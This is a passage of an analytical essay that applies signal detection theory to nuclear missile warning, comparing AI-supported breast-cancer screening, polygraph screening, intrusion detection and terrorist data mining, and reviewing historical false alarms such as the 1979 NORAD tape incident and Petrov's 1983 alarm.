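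This is a good argument for the "confidence-scored alerts" that the Pentagon wants from its new AI system. Unlike a bare alarm, a score lets each user apply a threshold suited to the response, provided the score reflects the real base rate. But if the alerts go straight into an automated workflow, someone has to set the threshold in advance.

Thresholds should also fall as the danger rises. If the chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000 per day, the likelihood ratio needed to disperse bombers falls from 365 to about 1. False alarms then come about once in 800 days instead of once in 86 years, but 44% of alarms are true instead of 8%. It can therefore be right to accept more false alarms in a crisis, even though each alarm is weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 800 instead of 9,900.

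### Who sets the costs

In practice, people rarely write these costs down. Swets and colleagues note that judges and many other officials are reluctant to set thresholds that depend openly on costs and benefits. They write that no court has ever put a number on how many safe people doctors should confine to avoid releasing one violent patient. Officials who name such a figure invite criticism that they could avoid by appealing to experience. Scurich (2022) finds the same problem in aviation security, where officials rely on unstated assumptions about the tolerable trade-off. He proposes a software tool that would show them what different thresholds imply.

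When nobody states how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, whoever builds the equipment often chooses the threshold. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers chose thresholds without publishing their reasons. One test caught 95% of infections with a false-alarm rate of 17%, while another caught 92% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The manufacturers had set these thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, and didn't change them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Buyers can cause the same problem. Purchasers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers complied.

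Individual operators can also set the threshold themselves. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks in them. Among the 121 who used ultrasound, false-alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%. Some of the differences reflected skill, but each technician was also applying their own threshold.

People who agree on a probability can still disagree about whether it is high enough to act on. In a survey that Swets and colleagues cite, a quarter of the medical directors of AIDS testing centres would start discussing a shorter life expectancy with a patient once the chance of infection passed 15%, while half would wait until it reached 95%. Military and political leaders could disagree just as widely about how likely an attack must be to justify an alarm.

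### Pressure after a missed attack

A publicised mistake can move a threshold without anyone deciding to move it. McClelland suggests this happened after an Iraqi jet attacked a US warship off Bahrain in 1987. The ship's crew had tracked the jet but had not judged it hostile. Fourteen months later, the crew of the USS Vincennes, another American ship in the Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland sees a similar sequence in the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

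McClelland presents this as speculation, and two pairs of events cannot establish a cause, since each later mistake had its own circumstances. The underlying mechanism has better support, because many laboratory experiments have found that people shift their thresholds when the consequences of misses and false alarms change. Different offices may also learn opposite lessons. In McClelland's account, terrorism analysts came to fear blame for a miss, while weapons analysts grew wary of overstating their evidence after Iraq.

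If pressure after a missed attack led officials to lower the alarm threshold, raising the illustrative system's hit rate from 99% to 99.9% with the same sensor, false alarms would increase from one every 27 years to more than one every two years. The chance that an alarm was true would fall from 2.6% to about 0.2%.

### Proposals for intelligence analysis and deterrence

McClelland wants intelligence agencies to use signal detection theory to evaluate their forecasts. Analysts would attach a probability or a category to each forecast, and separate researchers would later compare the forecasts with events. Unlike a single famous failure, this comparison would show whether an office struggled to tell threats from harmless events or could tell them apart but had its threshold in the wrong place. The remedies differ, because better sources or methods may raise d′, while an office can fix a badly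 placed threshold just by deciding to move it.

A National Academies report lists signal detection theory among the methods that US intelligence agencies have neglected. One difficulty is that analysts often write forecasts too vague to score. McClelland searched recent unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most formal joint judgements, and found that they often used words like "could" and rarely used the standard likelihood terms they define. Feedback has helped in other fields. Dutch weather forecasters who received their scores after a year of making probability forecasts were markedly more accurate by the end of the second year.

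Scorekeeping should work for coups, missile tests and troop movements, which happen often enough to tally. But skill at those questions may not carry over to recognising preparations for a nuclear attack.

*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* uses the likelihood-ratio rule to determine when NATO should launch its bombers on warning of a missile attack. Bombers can turn back, unlike missiles, but an adversary might see them take off and launch in response. The paper measures harm in expected deaths and concludes that no achievable false-alarm rate could justify launching if the possible scale of the war is unlimited. If satellites could confirm that only ten missiles were coming, each able to kill at most a million people, launching could be rational at a likelihood ratio of about 6.

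The general point is plausible, since knowing the size of an attack limits what a leader stands to lose by waiting. The figure of 6 is much less reliable, because the paper compares a yearly chance of attack of 8.8%, taken from the history of wars between states, with a false-alarm probability from radar imaging, which is not a yearly rate. If the system made one judgement a day, the odds against attack would rise from about 10 to 1 to about 4,100 to 1, and the likelihood ratio needed would rise from 6 to about 2,500. The paper also assumes that the system never misses an attack, which removes the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms that makes a threshold hard to choose.

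### Where the theory runs out

All these calculations assume that we know the shape of both curves. We can estimate the harmless curve from many quiet days, but we have only simulations and test launches for estimating the attack curve.

d′ cannot be calculated when a system has never raised a false alarm, because a rate of zero has no z-score. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the usual remedy is to count half a false alarm. Ten years of daily judgements without a false alarm would then give a rate of 1 in 7,300, and twenty years would give 1 in 14,600. The estimate therefore depends more on the length of the test than on the quality of the sensor. No such correction can provide a hit rate when there have been no attacks.

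The most serious weakness is in the tails, the thin outer ends of the curves. A normal curve falls away very fast, which is why the launch threshold in the illustration gives only one false alarm in 20,000 years. Readings from real harmless events may not follow that curve. Suppose that once in 100,000 days, or about 274 years, a fault or an exercise produces data that look exactly like a real attack. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this, but the chance that a launch alarm is true would fall from 94% to about 21%. Raising the threshold would not help, because the false readings would be as strong as the real ones. For events this rare, a calculated d′ reflects the assumed shape of the curve more than it reflects the sensor.

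The costs are even harder to estimate. If a leader treats a missed attack as infinitely bad, the formula sets the threshold at zero, so any reading justifies a launch. If the leader instead treats a mistaken launch as infinitely bad, no reading justifies one. If the leader treats both as infinitely bad, the ratio of the two costs is undefined.

The formula depends only on the ratio between the two harms, however, and sometimes a rough bound on it is enough. Launching would not stop warheads already in flight, so missing a real attack loses only what a prompt launch would have achieved beyond a later one. That loss may be fairly small for a country whose submarines could still retaliate after an attack. In the illustration, an alarm with a 2.6% chance of being true would justify a launch only if failing to launch during a real attack were at least 37 times as bad as starting a nuclear war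 by mistake.

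## What mass screening programmes show about rare targets

Doctors, security agencies and computer administrators also search huge numbers of harmless cases for a few dangerous ones, so they face the same base-rate problem as warning officers. Some of them have far more cases to learn from. Breast-cancer screening works well despite rare targets, even though a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is a much weaker test than the illustrative warning system. Screening for spies and terrorists has mostly gone badly. Much of the difference comes from how programmes follow up the first alarm.

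### AI in breast-cancer screening

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software first rated each mammogram's risk, then two radiologists read the high-risk ones and one read the rest (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also gave the radiologists decision support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that the hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and that the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

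The trial counted as misses the cancers that appeared between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the result rules out AI being more than 20% worse on this measure.

AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. At these rates, roughly 30% of alarms were true with AI and 25% without. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, slightly more were called back for further tests with AI (2.2% against 2.0%), but the false-positive rate was the same, so most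 of the additional women recalled apparently did have cancer.

AI can therefore find more of the rare targets without raising more false alarms. It increased d′, the signal detection theory measure of how well targets are distinguished from non-targets, from about 2.8 to 3.0, and the Swedish programme used the gain to find more cancers.

A mammogram read with AI has a likelihood ratio of about 54, compared with 9,900 for the illustrative warning system. Yet about 30% of the mammogram alarms are true, compared with 2.6% of the warning system's, because cancer is a much less rare target. About 8 in 1,000 of the women had cancer, which is some 2,900 times the illustration's probability of an attack on a given day.

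The German study PRAIM was larger but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women, and its 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives results before and after statistical adjustment, and the two sets partly disagree.

| PRAIM | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw |
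|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Share of recalls that were cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% | 14.5% | 15.6% |

The adjustment was necessary because the software tagged many images as normal before anyone opened them, and some radiologists read those images with the AI but switched to their usual software for the rest. The comparison group therefore received more of the women with cancer. Some teams also used the AI far more than others. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for both problems and found no sign of remaining bias in their checks. The rise in detection is fairly secure, since detection also rose in MASAI, but the improvement in positive predictive value depends on the correction.

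PRAIM's software also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only after a radiologist had judged an image harmless, so that it would not influence the first reading. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Only about 9% of the alerts led to the diagnosis of a cancer that the radiologists would otherwise have missed. The share of alerts that were correct may be higher, because nobody yet knows how many of the rejected ones were right.

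A laboratory can confirm a screening alarm as cancer, yet finding that cancer may not help the patient. In PRAIM, over half of the increase in cancers found came from a very early form, confined to the milk ducts, that may never become dangerous. MASAI is somewhat reassuring because its hit rate rose for invasive cancers but not for the early form.

### How several weak tests add up to a diagnosis

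German screening has several stages. If either radiologist is suspicious, both discuss the images with a senior colleague. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound, and doctors may then take a tissue sample (a biopsy). The figures for all women in PRAIM, with and without AI, show how the share of real cancers rises from stage to stage.

| Stage | Women who reached it | Share diagnosed with cancer |
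|---|---|---|
| Screening | 461,818 | 0.6% |
| Discussion between radiologists | 54,337 | 5% |
| Recall for further tests | 19,330 | 15% |
| Biopsy recommended | 4,824 | 60% |

About 95% of the first alarms are false, but each one immediately leads only to another look at the images. The later tests are more expensive and more unpleasant, but few women need them. Each adds information that the mammogram did not contain. A biopsy, for example, lets a laboratory look directly for cancer cells. Because these later tests follow, a programme can use a sensitive first test even though it raises many false alarms.

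### Polygraph tests for spies

The US Department of Energy has used polygraphs, which measure physical responses such as heart rate, to screen employees of its nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates how well such a test could perform on a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that includes ten spies. It assumes an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which is higher than the research gives reason to expect.

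| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

With the stricter threshold, the test would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly but miss eight of the ten spies. The council concluded that the choice was unacceptable and that the test was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening.

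Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than the table suggests. All 57 studies the council used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, in which the participant knew exactly what to lie about. Screeners ask vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information. Field studies also often had no reliable way to tell who had lied.

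The council compared the polygraph with medical screening, where a test for a rare condition is normally either far more accurate or followed by a better test. No better test exists for people who fail a polygraph, so security officers would have to investigate all 1,606. The council advised using a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. Combining several imperfect tests should help in principle, but the council found no serious research on combining them to detect spies.

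The council thought polygraphs probably also deter some people from spying and prompt others to confess. These effects depend more on people believing in the test than on its accuracy. The same belief can lead officials to relax other safeguards.

Six years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both ending the screening and focusing it more narrowly among the options for Congress. A narrower focus could help a great deal if it raised the base rate. If other evidence had reduced the 10,000 employees to 100, still including all ten spies, the same test at the more sensitive threshold would flag eight spies and about 14 loyal employees. Spies would then make up 36% of those who failed.

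### People miss what they rarely see

Human searchers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%.

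Professional screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later test in which Wolfe's team gave airport screeners five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, where the screeners found a larger share of them. The improvement lasted into the fifth set, when weapons were rare again. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at spotting the rarest items.

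People seem to miss rare targets more often mainly because their threshold for reporting one rises. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. As targets became rarer, people demanded stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The size of the shift is less certain because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can be a sign that journals prefer striking results.

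Some of this shift is reasonable, because the best threshold also rises as targets become rarer. Someone who only wanted to minimise the number of mistakes would report almost nothing when targets were very rare, but that goal treats missing a bomb as no worse than opening a harmless bag.

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that the image had no target. In some classification tasks without feedback, the shift reverses, and people start counting milder cases as targets.

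Missile-warning officers usually learn within half an hour that an alarm was false, so they may become too sceptical. Intelligence analysts often never learn whether they were right, so they may begin to treat weaker signs as preparations for attack. Both predictions are guesses, because most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, far more often than attacks occur, and responding to a machine's alarm is a different task from searching an image.

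Researchers have tried many remedies:

- **More careful searching.** Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review attempts to delay people's answers, show them which areas they have not looked at, or film them while they work. None reduced the effect.
- **Picking the likeliest item.** Asking people which item looks most like a target removed the effect, but it also produced a suspect in every image. When researchers added a second question, whether the item really was a target, the effect returned.
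- **Sharing the work.** In an experiment that *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes, pairs of people missed fewer targets in mammograms than individuals did. Other experiments with pairs found no benefit. Giving each searcher a different type of target also helped.
- **Bursts of frequent targets.** According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, and only short periods with many targets and feedback improved detection. They also increased false alarms.

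Becker and colleagues then tried spreading known targets through the whole task. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the real images. About half of the students saw 50 test images scattered among the real ones, all containing a T. The others saw 50 test images in a single burst, half of them containing a T. Both methods helped the students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or below. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the test images, so practice with one did little for the other.

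Airports already do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. A warning centre could insert simulated attacks, but the students' results suggest that this would mostly help staff detect attacks that resemble the simulated ones. It would also be more dangerous than in an airport, because someone could mistake a simulated attack for a real one.

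### Intruders in a computer network

Computer security is closer to automated warning because software makes the first judgement on every event. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records and has two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000 records.

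| False-alarm rate per record | Hit rate | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% |

When targets are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the hit rate. Axelsson doubted that an administrator would keep responding to alarms if even half of them were false, but found no computer security experiments that tested this.

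He then compared the rate of 1 in 100,000 with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between about 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been true. A few came close to the target. Most of the good results came from software that looks for traces of known attacks, and detection fell sharply when the attacks were new. These detectors are more than 25 years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current software, but the calculation still applies.

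Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers produce more records while intrusions do not increase at the same pace. Adding data feeds to a strategic warning system could have the same effect if each feed brings its own false alarms and the software does not use the feeds to check one another.

A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, accepts the base-rate problem but rejects the conclusion that such alarms are useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting is sensible where an intruder does limited damage in the meantime, but a missile crew has much less time to wait.

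### Data mining for terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies considered searching personal records for patterns that might reveal terrorists. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that such searches could not work.

Software that screens a population for terrorists has few examples to learn from. Companies train fraud-detection software on thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each is planned differently. Screening would also produce many false alarms, because a system that was 99% accurate would flag about three million innocent people in a population of 300 million. If it were looking for the 19 hijackers of 2001, only about one in 160,000 of the people it flagged would be a hijacker.

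Jonas and Harper acknowledge that a high share of false alarms is sometimes acceptable. More than 90% of the people whom marketers select as likely customers buy nothing, but each mistake costs the company perhaps a dollar. A mistaken terrorism investigation wastes investigators' time and intrudes on an innocent person's life.

Their main example is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, compiled after the attacks. He searched for traits that he thought might suggest links to terrorism, including religion and ethnicity, and found 1,200 people, five of them hijackers. Jonas and Harper count this as a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong. That seems too harsh, since hijackers were about 66,000 times as common on the list as in the population, and investigators could have checked 1,200 people. They also object, much more convincingly, that Asher chose the traits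 after he knew who the attackers were, so his list is weak evidence of what he could have found beforehand.

Jonas and Harper recommend starting from known suspects instead. In August 2001, US officials knew that two associates of al-Qaeda were probably in the country. Both were future hijackers, and members of the group were linked to one another by shared addresses, phone numbers and credit cards. Following such links also raises the base rate, because an associate of a known terrorist is far more likely to be involved than a random member of the public.

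Other researchers thought the critics had made the problem look too hard. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, objected that most technical critiques made simplistic assumptions about the data and the design of such systems. According to Jensen's summary, their simulation of a more realistic system showed that both accuracy and the effect on privacy could be substantially better. A briefing slide on the website of EFF, a digital rights group, suggests that this is possible because information about a flagged person's connections could eventually reveal the system's mistake. Taipale (2007) told the US Senate that many of those who predicted too many false positives had misunderstood the technology.

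These replies weaken the argument from false alarms, because a system with several stages can remove many false alarms before anyone acts. They are a weaker answer to the argument from missing examples, because simulations depend on assumptions about how terrorists behave. The National Research Council mostly agreed with the critics in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). According to a news report quoted by the blog The Noisy Channel (2008), the council called automatic identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

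A more modest version of the idea has survived. Chatham House (2019) argued that predictive AI could direct attention to the people or places most likely to pose a threat, so that fewer citizens would face invasive monitoring. That could work if people flagged by mistake faced only a light check, as happens in breast screening.

### What missile warning and intelligence warning lack

Four features help breast screening to cope with rare targets. Missile warning and intelligence warning have some of them, but neither has all four.

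| Feature | Breast screening | Missile warning | Intelligence warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable, independent second test | Yes | Yes, radar | Only partly |
| Time to carry it out | Weeks | Minutes | Often days or longer |
| Known outcomes | For most cases | For false alarms | Often unclear |
| Many real cases | Thousands | None | Few |

Missile warning has an advantage because its procedure already includes a second test, a radar check. In the illustration, suppose a second test were only as strong as a mammogram read with AI, which has a likelihood ratio of 54. If its errors were fully independent of the first system's, agreement between the two would raise the chance that an alarm was true from 2.6% to about 59%.

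Intelligence agencies can look for more evidence, such as new satellite images or intercepted messages, but nothing they collect is as conclusive as a biopsy. Troops near a border may be there to attack, to exercise or to threaten, and their government may not yet have decided which.

In German screening, follow-up usually takes less than two weeks for women who turn out not to have cancer. A missile-warning crew has minutes, which is enough for a radar check but not for a long investigation. Only the arrival or absence of warheads would settle the question as conclusively as a biopsy does. Intelligence warning usually has time for further checks, and its early responses can be mild, such as moving a satellite or calling an ambassador. That advantage shrinks if the adversary can prepare an attack quickly or out of sight.

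Screening programmes eventually find out about most of their mistakes. Further tests reveal false alarms, and many missed cancers become apparent within a couple of years. Missile-warning crews also soon find out about false alarms, but they have had no chance to learn how often they would miss an attack, because none has occurred.

Intelligence warning often lacks both kinds of feedback. A warning may help prevent the attack that would have proved it right, and if an adversary abandons its preparations, an agency that overlooked them may never find out.

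Cancer screening provides many real cases for developing and testing AI. The developers of PRAIM's software trained and validated it on more than two million images, and set its thresholds using separate past cases from German screening. MASAI had roughly 400 cancers in each group, including those that screening missed, yet the improvement in the hit rate exceeded what chance could explain by only a modest margin. At the illustration's rate of one attack in a thousand years, a warning system would need about 400,000 years to record 400 attacks.

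Missile warning has plenty of tests and space launches from which to learn what a missile looks like. Intelligence agencies have some invasions and mobilisations to study, but these differ from one another as much as terrorist plots do. Unlike tumours, the opponents in both fields can change their behaviour to avoid detection.

### Whether AI could improve warning as much as screening

MASAI is a good reason to expect that AI could improve some warning sensors, but a similar improvement would do little to make an alarm more credible. MASAI's main gain was in the hit rate, which is already 99% in the illustration, so a lower false-alarm rate would help more there.

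Screening has produced some gains of that kind too. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists had skipped every image the AI tagged normal, recalls would have fallen by 15% while detection stayed higher than without AI. The European expert panel cites another study, also not randomised, in which AI reduced false positives by 32%. In the illustration, a 32% reduction would raise the chance that an alarm is true from 2.6% to only 3.8%.

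AI may be able to reduce false alarms more in missile warning than in breast screening. Radiologists and AI are both limited by what a mammogram shows, and some tumours barely appear on it. Some false missile alarms, however, may have causes that software can easily recognise. Developers can train AI on many real examples of solar glare, routine launches and faulty sensors, though not of attacks.

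## The false-alarm record of missile warning and the check by a second sensor

The best-known false alarms in missile warning had different causes: simulated data, a faulty chip, sunlight and a scientific rocket. Each time, the people on duty seem to have compared the alarm with other evidence, and no one fired. This check is less useful if the second source can be wrong for the same reason as the first, and AI could make such shared errors more or less likely.

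| Alarm | Cause | How far it got | What probably stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | Simulated attack data in the live system | Threat Assessment Conference | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980, United States | Faulty chip in a communications device | Threat Assessment Conference | Sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Duty officer reported it upwards as false | Too few missiles and no confirmation |
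| 25 January 1995, Russia | Scientific rocket from Norway | President Yeltsin | Satellites showed no launches from US missile fields |

### Faults inside the warning network

On 9 November 1979, a massive Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, but the president was not aboard. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews on the Great Plains strapping themselves into their combat chairs.

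The records are less clear about the cause than the usual explanation, which is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Investigators could not reproduce the failure after four months. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

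Officers ended the alarm by looking at the raw data. The satellites had detected no launches, and staff at the radar sites saw no attack. Relations with Moscow were calm enough that some people doubted the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that it took six minutes to reach a decision.

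The 1980 alarms came from a device that put NORAD's findings into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip turned some of the zeros into 2s at random.

The fault first appeared on 28 May and lasted six seconds, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter. Early on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later, they showed more. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. As a precaution, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

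Within minutes, all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the missiles did not appear in any order that an attack would follow, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The level an alarm reached is therefore only a rough guide to how seriously people took it.

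NORAD changed its software to recognise the error if it recurred. The error recurred on 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and the change did not immediately catch it. Bomber crews started their engines again, but the alarm did not escalate to a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

Until then, NORAD's staff could not see what their system was sending to the other command posts. Engineers added a display that showed it and gave the test messages a different format. They also built a separate site for testing software. In its audit *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, GAO expected this site to keep test data out of the live system. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers now had to compare NORAD's figures with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The senators also wondered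 whether officers busy tracing a fault could have dealt with a real attack if one had followed the stray data.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that a 3 a.m. call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and a third cancelled the alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., which fits the time of the first call, and the chip that caused it by turning zeros into 2s could have produced the number 2,200. However, Gates attributed the alarm to an exercise tape, which fits the November date.

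### Sunlight and a scientific rocket

Soviet early-warning satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and sunlight reflected from clouds would not confuse the detectors. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that sunlight confused the detectors anyway. The system, about a year old, falsely reported one missile and then four more.

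Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm to his superiors as false. He later gave several reasons. His instructors had told him to expect a massive strike. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes him as saying that people "don't start it with only five missiles". He distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) notes that he had also checked for visual confirmation of a launch. He also spoke of a gut feeling and of not wanting to start a third world war.

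The small number of missiles was good evidence of a false alarm if the Americans would attack in the way Petrov had learned to expect. The lack of a radar signal was weak evidence at first, because missiles from America would not have come into view for several more minutes. His fear of starting a war was not evidence about whether missiles were coming. In signal detection terms, it concerned the harm a false alarm could do, which was a good reason to demand stronger evidence.

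Petrov, whom many accounts credit with preventing a nuclear war, probably stopped the alarm several steps before a launch. Podvig agrees that such an alarm could have started a chain of decisions leading to retaliation, and that it came at an extremely tense time, but he describes several further barriers. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Leaders would first have had to hold a conference call and send a "preliminary command" to connect the system. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before seeking a launch order.

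On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from an island off Norway. NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues explain why it looked like an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. The research rocket's first two stages fell away too low for the radars to detect. Its burnt-out third stage then coasted into view behind the fourth, at about the speed and distance of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage moved like a Trident's second stage, and both rockets shed their nosecones at a similar height and speed.

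The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that land-based American missiles would take to Moscow. A high-altitude nuclear explosion there could have blinded the radars before a larger attack.

President Boris Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm, and Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes. Russia's satellites could show that no missiles had left the American missile fields, which probably explains the decision to wait, but they could not reliably rule out Trident missiles fired from the Atlantic or Pacific. Much of this is inference, because Moscow had released no official details when Forden and colleagues wrote. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, Podvig and other specialists think people have seriously exaggerated the danger, while one US expert wrote in 2013 that a global nuclear war "almost started by mistake".

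### How often alarms occurred

Official yearly counts exist for a short period.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Hart and Goldwater published the figures for 1979 and the first half of 1980. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, reproduces a February 1984 letter from the Air Force's Space Command that gives the full series. The two sources agree on the 1979 figures.

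Nobody seems to have published counts for 1984 or later, and Barrett and colleagues were still using the 1977–1983 range in 2013. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off any alert measures, but he gave no yearly counts.

Routine conferences dealt with sensor changes and with launches that were neither threatening nor ambiguous. The other display conferences are closer to what most people would call alarms, and officers held 999 of them in seven years. Six led to a Threat Assessment Conference, none led to a Missile Attack Conference, and none concerned a real attack.

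Marsh attributes the rise from 43 to 255 a year to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for convening a conference. The counts leave out some errors. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communications device sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these failures before June 1980.

Hart and Goldwater list the causes of the four Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980 as the simulated data, the chip, the Soviet exercise near the Kuril Islands, and a falling rocket body that a radar in Oregon reported as a missile. Marsh writes that in all six cases since 1978 the sensor site had no sign of a launch. That can't be right for the Oregon case, where the false report came from the sensor site itself, or for the Kuril case, where the missiles were real.

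Six such conferences in seven years is about one every fourteen months. If the illustrative warning system raised false alarms that often, only about 1 alarm in 870 would be true on a quiet day, compared with 1 in 38 at its usual rate.

### Estimates of accidental war from these counts

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's figures in *Accidental Nuclear War* to estimate that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. The estimate assumes a policy of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on evidence of an incoming attack, before any warhead lands. They argued that both superpowers expected to be forced into this policy because missiles with short flight times would leave almost no time to decide.

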